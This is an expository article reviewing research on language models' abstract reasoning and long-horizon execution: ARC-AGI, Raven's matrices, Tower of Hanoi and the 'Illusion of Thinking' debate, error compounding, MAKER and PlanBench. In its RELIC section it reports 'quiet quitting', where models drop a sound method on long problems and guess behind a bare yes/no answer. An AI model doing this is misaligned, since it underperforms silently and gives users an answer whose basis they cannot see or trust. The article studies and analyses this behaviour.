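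In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which of these counts. The only feedback is whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, so the player has to notice the change and find the new rule. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses the player took to complete it, and an unfinished rule scores zero.

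GPT-5 averaged 0.85 on the text version with three possible rules, above the "human" score of 0.71. Haznitrama and colleagues calculated the human score rather than measuring it in people. They assumed a flawless player with the worst possible luck, who makes two wrong guesses and then five right ones (5 ÷ 7). The comparison shows that GPT-5 finds and drops simple rules efficiently, but not that it does so better than people.

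Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.84 in text, almost as well as GPT-5, but only 0.11 when the cards were pictures. The rules and feedback were the same, so Grok must have had trouble mainly with reading the cards. A test of working memory, in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens, gave a similar result. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had perfect scores on the harder text version but only 0.63 and 0.79 with images. Weaker models failed mostly by naming boxes that did not exist, so a low score on a memory test may have little to do with memory. In the versions with images, Grok 4.1 Fast made this error 78 times per run on average, and reopened a box it had already found empty only about four times.

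Models' difficulty with grid puzzles isn't only due to poor vision. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the solver chooses which of eight candidates completes a three-by-three table of patterns with the last one missing. With images, GPT-5 got 28% right and Gemini 3 Pro 40%, while an earlier study had found an average of 81% for people. But GPT-5 got only 54% on text versions, where each pattern was a string of characters. When Haznitrama and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found elaborate theories about symmetry across the whole table where a simple local rule, such as joining two strings together, was enough.

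The best text score, 69%, came from Grok 4 Fast with its reasoning switched off. The researchers had switched it off because the model used up its output allowance before it answered, so part of the weakness on this test may come from poor control of effort. The text puzzles have no human score and were not translations of the picture puzzles, so the gap between text and picture scores is only a rough measure of how much working from images lowers performance.

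### What "abstract reasoner" would have to mean

In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), Gendron and colleagues attributed the models' poor scores to difficulty recognizing new abstract patterns. They found that the models also did badly when choosing among only a few answers, and concluded that the models understood the task but could not find the pattern.

The retraining experiment by Yun and colleagues casts doubt on that diagnosis. LLaMA2-7b became nearly perfect on text versions of Raven's matrices and of the puzzle about which objects switch on a light, and retraining only the embedding layer worked about as well on these tasks as adapting all the layers. The embedding layer converts each token separately, so it cannot compare or combine clues, and the frozen layers must have done that.

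Yun and colleagues then gave the frozen model a small vision network, which they trained from scratch on the task. The combined system scored 95.5% on the light puzzle from pictures of the individual objects. Given a perfect written description, the unmodified LLaMA2 had done worse than guessing, and GPT-4 had scored 66.4%. The combined system's results were much less even across nine word-learning tests with five possible answers each. It got 100% on colours and 99.5% on numbers, but 17% on spatial relations and 19% on a test of what a speaker implies, about what guessing would give. Retraining the embedding layer also did not overcome the model's failure on the ARC grid puzzles, which Yun and colleagues attribute to the puzzles' complexity and length.

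Whether LLaMA2 is an abstract reasoner therefore depends on the definition. LLaMA2 qualifies to some extent if an abstract reasoner only has to contain processing that works on many kinds of material, but not if it has to cope with unfamiliar material immediately. That second standard would also count against a good chess player who can't follow a game in a notation she has never seen. Nobody would conclude that she can't play chess, because she could learn the notation in a few minutes.

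How much help a system needs matters more than whether it needs any. Retraining LLaMA2 for Raven's matrices used up to 8,000 examples. Once the model had practiced on one type of matrix, 80 examples of a related type were enough for it to do about as well, though mostly because the vocabulary was already familiar. A useful test of abstraction would therefore limit how much a system can learn about a task before solving it.

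### A new rule in every puzzle

François Chollet built such a test on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Practice can produce skill at any one task, so he wanted tasks that nobody could practise for. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), each task has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the rule turns the first grid into the second. It then receives a new grid and has two attempts to produce the result, in which every cell must be correct. According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, the tasks assume only knowledge that children have before they are about four, such as what an object is, what it means for one thing to be inside another, and how to count a few things.

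Here is an invented task, much simpler than most real ones. Each grid is a single row of numbers. Each number stands for a colour, which is how language models usually receive the puzzles.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 |
| 1 1 4 1 1 | 4 |
| 3 9 6 | ? |

The intended rule is to keep the colour of the middle cell, so the answer is 9. But another rule fits both examples: take the number that occurs least often or, if several tie, the second smallest of them. In the first row all three numbers occur once, and the second smallest is 5. In the second row only the 4 occurs once, so the rule gives 4. For the third row it gives 6. A person who saw coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, because colours have no natural order, but it is a reasonable guess for a system that receives digits.

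The human baseline depends on who is tested. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Melanie Mitchell's group, reports that the average person scored 64% on a somewhat easier public set. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved every task in the final set. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that some people can solve each task, and a typical person would score lower.

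### The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2

Scores by leading AI systems on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026. Comparing such scores requires knowing who ran the test and on which tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 120 "semi-private" tasks. It doesn't publish these, but it has to send them to the developers' servers, so they could leak. Competition entries run on another 120 tasks that no outside company has received. Developers also publish their own results, as four large laboratories did in 2025. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* has separate pages for verified and community results, labels preliminary results as unofficial, and leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run.

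Chollet and colleagues report scores from late 2025, partway through the rise. The best competition entry solved 24% of the fully private tasks, at $0.20 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% at $0.81 per task. ARC Prize verified that a harness from Poetiq, a company, raised Gemini's score to 54%, at $31 per task. Poetiq itself reported a comparable gain for Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

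Poetiq's harness is an example of what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. The system proposes a rule, tests it on the example pairs, and uses the errors to propose a better one. For the task above, it might first try "take the largest number". This gives 8 for the first row, where the right output is 5, so the system discards or changes the rule. One competitor's system wrote its candidate rules in ordinary language, and another's used Python. Reasoning models do something similar within their chain of thought. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

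A refinement loop can also adjust the weights of a network. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A system can therefore get a respectable score on ARC-AGI-1 without anything like general intelligence.

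These loops raise accuracy, but the extra computation counts against them under Chollet's definition. Poetiq's harness gained 23 percentage points at 38 times the cost. A loop can also check its rules only against the examples. In the invented task, the rule about the least common numbers fits both examples, so a loop could accept it and give the wrong answer.

Contamination also makes the scores harder to interpret. Chollet and colleagues think that models now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, even though the test tasks are hidden, because the public and private tasks are too similar. Their main evidence is Gemini 3's familiarity with ARC's colour code, and they can't say how much the overfitting raises scores. Practising on similar puzzles isn't cheating, since people also get better at ARC after doing hundreds of them, but a high score then measures a practised skill more than the ability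 to acquire a new one.

A high verified score on unpublished tasks is still good evidence that a model can infer rules from two or three examples, because it can't recall the answers unless near copies were in its training data. That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models lack something essential for the task. The score doesn't show that the same model would do well in an unfamiliar format, and ARC Prize has since moved to the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. A correct grid also doesn't show whether the model found the intended rule.

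### The intended rule or a shortcut

Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and asked them to state their rule along with each answer. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people had scored 91% on this benchmark and GPT-4 had scored 25%. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 could get 77% of the puzzles right on its first attempt when given the grids as text. People got 73% right on their first attempts in the original human study.

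The rule in one puzzle is to remove the highest and lowest objects in the grid, and Claude Sonnet 4 described it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the numerical value of their colour, and deleting the first two. That rule fits the examples, but it gave the wrong grid for the test. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the rule about the least common numbers for a ConceptARC puzzle whose intended answer is the middle colour, and there it happened to produce the right output.

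About 27% of the correct answers from both o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. The models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values, while people's more often mentioned objects and shapes. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates how far the models use humanlike abstractions.

The human figure is less certain than it looks, because about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers were too unclear to classify. People also saw coloured pictures while the models received digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Sorting by number is an understandable approach for a system that reads numbers. Researchers could measure how much the models depend on this approach by giving them the same puzzles with the colours renumbered.

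When the models saw pictures instead, accuracy understated their grasp of the concepts rather than overstating it. Even with Python tools, o3 produced the correct grid in only 29% of cases, but it stated the intended rule in 40%. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often understood a puzzle but failed to draw the answer, sometimes because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

All of this assumes that the stated rule was related to the answer. In more than 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined, the grid matched the rule, whether or not it was correct. This makes the rules useful evidence, though a model could still find an answer one way and describe it another way. When the researchers repeated 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe tendencies across many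 puzzles rather than a fixed method for each one. The researchers did not test newer models, so their work does not show how large the gap is in 2026 systems.

More test grids per puzzle would expose shortcuts without anyone having to interpret a rule, because a rule that works by luck on one grid will probably fail on another. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open-weight model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the individual grids, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

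If Qwen's errors were random, with a 63% chance of success on every grid, it would solve all ten grids in only about 1% of puzzles. A much higher share would mean that it had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly right one, or none, for many others. Accuracy also varied widely by concept, from 83% for puzzles about the centre of a grid to 40% for order and 33% for counting.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles with similar operations, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, produced similar activity inside the models even when their rules and scenes differed. Activity grouped together much less clearly for puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside and outside". The models therefore seem to have formed abstractions, though not always the ones the test's designers intended. The study covered only open-weight models and gave no human score on the new puzzles,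 so it does not show how consistently people or the strongest commercial systems would solve all ten grids.

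## Experiments with longer and longer puzzles

The ARC puzzles test whether a system can find a rule. Other experiments state the rules in the prompt and make the puzzle longer, to see whether a system that solves a small version can also solve a large one. Tower of Hanoi is the best-known example. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

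To move three disks, the player moves the top two to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the other two on top of it. Moving two disks takes three moves, so the total is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. The same recipe works for any height. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* disks, then

*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives *T*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the same procedure works for any number of disks.

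### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple published in June 2025, used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a single row. They can slide into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour, but can't move backward. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks but can move only the top block of a stack.

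| Puzzle | Length of the shortest solution | Where reasoning models broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks | about 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves for *n* checkers of each colour | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to the number of blocks | 30 blocks |

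The researchers compared models with and without written reasoning, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which works either way, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1, but measured only the accuracy of these. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out each list of moves. One illegal move made the answer wrong, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured from 25 answers has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The puzzle sizes at which models start to fail are therefore approximate, though a drop from near 100% to zero is not in doubt.

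On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, even when the researchers gave the ordinary models enough attempts to use as many tokens as the reasoning models.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more reasoning, up to about the size at which their accuracy approached zero. Beyond that size they unexpectedly wrote less, although most of their answers were far below the token limit. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

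The researchers also extracted the solutions Claude tried while reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the correct solution late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it never found one and often stuck with an early mistake.

In a further experiment, the researchers included in the prompt a procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. If they had failed because they couldn't find a method, the procedure should have helped. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them, and that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

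### Objections and replies

In the same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures came mainly from the design of the test. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing.) One objection is that some answers are too long for a model to write out. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't pass at 13 disks, however well it reasons. Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model stopped partway through its list "to avoid making this too long".

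The token limit can't explain most of the result, because the models broke down by nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and answers the objection by reporting where the first mistake occurs. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. Stopping early would leave a list incomplete but wouldn't introduce wrong moves.

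The researchers also checked whether the errors came from randomness in how a model picks each token. They ran R1 at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable token. R1 failed on Hanoi at eight disks in this setting. With random sampling, it had solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. In Blocks World, R1 failed with four blocks at temperature zero but solved 44% of those puzzles with sampling. Random sampling therefore didn't cause the collapse, and it helped in these two puzzles.

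Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve such cases. The Apple researchers removed these cases but replied that their conclusion didn't depend on them, because the models already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. The first mistake could come as early as the fourth crossing.

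Lawsen also asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. The program was to be a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The Apple researchers object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. That is a fair objection to claims that the models could have discovered the method. But a model that can write the program knows the method, so it can't be failing at eight disks because it doesn't know how to solve the puzzle.

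Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed at about eight disks. This is good evidence that long answers are not the whole problem, although ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Splitting the task also makes each request harder in one way, because a model starting partway through has to work out where it is in the procedure, while a model writing the whole list can continue a pattern.

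Gemini did far better on River Crossing when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases. It reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so no actor is ever without their agent. This takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same round trip. Gemini also had little trouble with boats for two, which can carry at most three pairs across. The failure at three pairs that the Apple researchers emphasize therefore seems to have been a weakness of particular models in early 2025 rather than of reasoning models in general. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Five pairs is the most that such a boat can take across, so very few sequences of crossings work.

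### How small errors add up

A sharp collapse on long puzzles doesn't require any change in how a model reasons. Even if step accuracy *p* stays constant and errors are independent, the chance of completing *t* steps without an error is only *p*ᵗ. Setting this equal to the success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the formula for horizon length mentioned earlier:

*p*ᵗ = *s*, so *t* ln *p* = ln *s*, and the horizon length is *t* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

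When errors are rare, ln *p* is close to minus the error rate, so the horizon length for a 50% success rate is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate | Tallest Hanoi tower solved at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 6 disks |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 9 disks |
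| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 12 disks |

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this kind of calculation in 2023 to argue that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". If every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the probability that a long answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with its length. The argument assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself, as Sinha and colleagues note when they use similar assumptions.

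Even if all of these assumptions hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. Under the formula, a model with any fixed error rate will eventually fail, but the formula sets no lower limit on that rate. A model that errs once in a million steps would complete most tasks people care about. The assumption about correction is also doubtful, since reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. And a token is not the same as a step in an argument, because the same step can be worded correctly in many ways.

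The formula does explain why scores on Tower of Hanoi drop so suddenly. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would solve five disks 86% of the time, seven disks 53% and ten disks 0.6%. Plotted against the number of disks, these scores seem to collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every step. Sinha and colleagues draw an economic lesson from the same arithmetic. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

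However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves in any tower tall enough to make a mistake likely. But Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten. Something about the larger puzzle made the early moves less reliable, although the recipe was the same.

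### Execution when the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues think researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. In their view, a model that makes dozens of correct Hanoi moves before slipping evidently knows the plan but fails to carry it out. Their running-total task tests execution alone. The prompt supplies the dictionary and the words whose values the model must add, so the model needs no planning or outside knowledge. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn.

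The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and did not let them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the small ones could also do a single step.

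Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. The text might have become too long for the models to use well, or the models' earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' previous answers with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

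With a completely correct history, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained errors, and more errors made it worse. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has been going, so they tend to follow wrong sums with more wrong sums. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfectly accurate through 100 turns of correct history, but past errors still made them less accurate.

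Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue existing patterns. A simpler explanation is that they worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning never referred to earlier answers. Ordinary models also did better when the researchers deleted the earlier turns. Asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

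Finally, the researchers gave each model a whole list of words in one turn and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. This test produced the figures given earlier for DeepSeek-V3, R1 and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, these figures would imply about one mistake in 1,900 steps for Claude and one in 9,800 for GPT-5.

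These results don't transfer directly to other tasks. A model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a Hanoi move depends on all the moves before it. Formal limits on what a network can compute in one pass therefore affect the two tasks differently. But the addition task does show that models can fail at a long task even when they have the plan, the knowledge and the ability to do every step.

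### A million moves without a mistake

If execution is the obstacle, better error correction should remove it. The Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and by the horizon formula a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million to solve it half the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used error correction to make every move correctly, even though its models had a far higher error rate. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were enough.

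Their system, MAKER, splits the task into single moves. Each call to the model receives only what it needs for one move, and its answer supplies the information for the next call. No call includes a long history, so earlier mistakes can't influence later ones in the way Sinha and colleagues observed. The system discards answers that show signs of error, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made a reasoning mistake too.

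For each move, the system asks repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is just one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

If the model is right 99% of the time, it has practically no chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle with a single vote per move. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a million, and the whole run then has a 34% chance of success. Requiring a lead of four reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in 100 million, and the run succeeds 99% of the time. A lead of four takes roughly four calls per move, or more than four million in total.

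Voting works here because it takes place after every step. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over complete answers to long sums, models could handle only slightly longer lists. On a long task, nearly every complete answer contains an error somewhere, and the errors differ, so there may be no correct majority. Voting after every step works only if the right move is more likely than any particular wrong one. If a model tends to make the same wrong move in some position, more votes make that mistake more certain.

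The run shows that a system can execute a task extremely reliably without a better model, at least when the task divides into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues started with the task already divided and leave open how a system could find the steps itself. They also concede that a short program solves Tower of Hanoi, and say they chose the puzzle to study reliability. Many practical tasks have no agreed list of steps, and the right next step may depend on a plan that nobody has made yet.

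### Less reasoning on harder problems

Execution errors don't explain why models write less when a puzzle gets harder, because the same thing happened in a task from formal linguistics that has no long list of moves to write out. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) gave models a set of invented grammar rules and a string of invented words, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the rules could produce the string. A rule might say that S can become A followed by B, and others might turn A and B into further symbols, until only words are left. The grammars had up to 500 of these branching rules, and the strings had up to 50 words.

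Random guessing would get half the questions right. OpenAI's o3 got 70%, o4-mini 59% and GPT-4.1 54%, while three small open models were at or slightly below 50%. Most models did well on short strings and small grammars, but as the number of branching rules approached 500, no model did better than guessing. The researchers tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so those models were more than a year old by the time of publication.

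The standard method for this task takes computation that grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length requires eight times as much. The models' reasoning grew much more slowly, peaked at about a tenth of the token limit, and then got shorter as the strings got longer. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the GPT-4.1 models' written reasoning as attempts to apply the rules or as guesses based on superficial features, such as the string's length. The models mostly applied the rules on short strings but increasingly guessed on longer ones, with the change coming at about the length where their reasoning began to shrink.

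OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers inferred from how little these models write that they also guess. This is plausible, since their accuracy on large grammars is near chance, but it is not proven, because the cubic figure is for a method that handles every case, and a model might reject some random strings with much less work.

Petty and colleagues call this behaviour "quiet quitting", though the evidence doesn't establish that the model decides to give up. Training may instead have rewarded answers of a certain length, or included few examples in which thousands of tokens of routine work led to a correct answer. Whatever the cause, a model that abandons a sound method will fail even if it could have carried the method out, and a user who sees only "yes" or "no" can't tell that the model abandoned it.

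The researchers also trained two small Gemma models on examples of the task, in case the models had failed to understand it, but accuracy did not improve. This is unsurprising given the theorems about single passes, because the examples contained only the final answers and so taught the models to answer without any working.

### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It kept Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, measuring water with two jugs, sums in which letters stand for digits, and Boolean satisfiability, in which the task is to find true or false values that meet a list of logical conditions. A program checked every answer.

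The study reports that models were highly accurate on the easy versions, but their accuracy dropped suddenly, often by more than 50%, at a different point for each puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and being good at one kind of puzzle did not make a model good at others. The results suggest that much newer models than those in Apple's study still failed on large puzzles.

The interpretation by Utsho and colleagues is weaker, because their own formula for Tower of Hanoi contradicts it. They propose that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. But their formula raises the step accuracy to the power of the number of moves, which they describe as producing a "sharp collapse". A model that follows the algorithm perfectly except for rare random errors would therefore show the same pattern that they attribute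 to heuristics.

Several of the added puzzles are also hard for any method. Random satisfiability problems with three terms per condition are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per variable, according to the study. A conventional solver with a time limit would also start to fail near that ratio on large enough problems, and nobody would conclude that it was matching patterns. The checking program for Checker Jumping also accepts jumps over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid, but this error could only make the models' scores too high.

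### Planning, execution or the test

Flaws in the tests caused some of the reported failures. No model could have solved River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three, or written out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks within 64,000 tokens. Lawsen found a subtler problem in the original Blocks World prompt, which asked for the shortest solution although the simulator accepted any correct one. A correct solution is easy to find, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding the shortest one. A model that followed the prompt would therefore have worked on a much harder problem than the one the researchers were grading. The prompt in the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* asks only for a sequence of moves.

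The experiment with supplied algorithms is also less conclusive than it appears. For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers supplied a procedure that gives the correct moves, so the experiment does test execution. For Checker Jumping, however, they supplied a trial-and-error search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to explore many wrong paths and remember where it has been, so the failure to benefit from it doesn't show that the model can't execute a known plan.

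Models from the first half of 2025 seem to have failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight to twelve disks mostly because of errors in execution. They could write a program to solve the puzzle and often made dozens of correct moves before going wrong. Giving them the algorithm didn't help because they already knew it. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let two copies of Gemini take turns, the pair struggled from four disks upwards. They rarely broke a rule, but often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to the goal, which means they had lost track of the plan rather than made an error in carrying it out.

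River Crossing with three to five pairs is better evidence of trouble with planning, because the solutions are short and small errors have little chance to build up. Bad luck would explain a failure at the fourth of 11 crossings only if the model's error rate were very high. Gemini's results with different boats suggest that the difficulty also depends on how few routes work. Even here, planning may not be the only cause. In one published attempt with only two pairs, Claude rejected a legal first crossing because it misapplied the rule about agents. No search for a plan can succeed if the model misjudges which moves are allowed. The Apple researchers also say that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are probably rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice.

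RELIC fits neither category well. The models could describe a sound method and use it on short strings, but they stopped using it on long ones. Making each step more reliable would not fix that. A harness could make a model follow the method by giving it one small step at a time, as MAKER does for Tower of Hanoi, but then people or another program would decide how to divide the work.

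## Experiments with formal planning problems

Researchers have tested whether a model can find the steps of a plan itself by using problems from automated planning, a branch of AI decades older than language models. The prompt states all the rules, so the model has to find only the plan, and a simple program can check the answer.

### States, actions and goals

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the solver can take it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which the goal is true.

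*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges blocks one at a time. A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The hand can't pick up the orange block straight away, because one precondition of picking up a block is that nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has four steps: lift the yellow block off the orange one, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one.

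Conventional planning programs, or classical planners, read such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, the action of putting down a block looks like this:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

Here "?ob" stands for any block. Before the action, the hand must be holding the block. Afterwards, the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty. One file describes the actions, and a second lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A checking program such as VAL starts from those facts and applies the plan's actions in order. It rejects the plan if an action's precondition is false when that action is applied, or if the goal is false at the end.

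GPT-4's six-step plan for the problem above is valid, although it unnecessarily moves the red block off the blue one and onto the table. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one with the lowest cost, which often means the fewest steps. Optimal planning is usually much harder because a solver has to rule out every plan with a lower cost. In Blocksworld, putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks gives a valid plan with at most four actions per block, but often with more moves than necessary.

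### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3% of them, and OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT for 6.8%. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a state and a list of legal actions, it predicted the resulting state correctly only 31.8% of the time. When an unexpected event moved the block that the hand was holding, GPT-4 found a new plan in 48.1% of cases.

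The best-known part of PlanBench is Mystery Blocksworld, an obfuscated version that gives the actions and facts unrelated names.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up a block | attack an object |
| put down a block | succumb |
| the block has nothing on top of it | province |
| the block is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand is holding the block | pain |
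| one block is on another | one object craves another |

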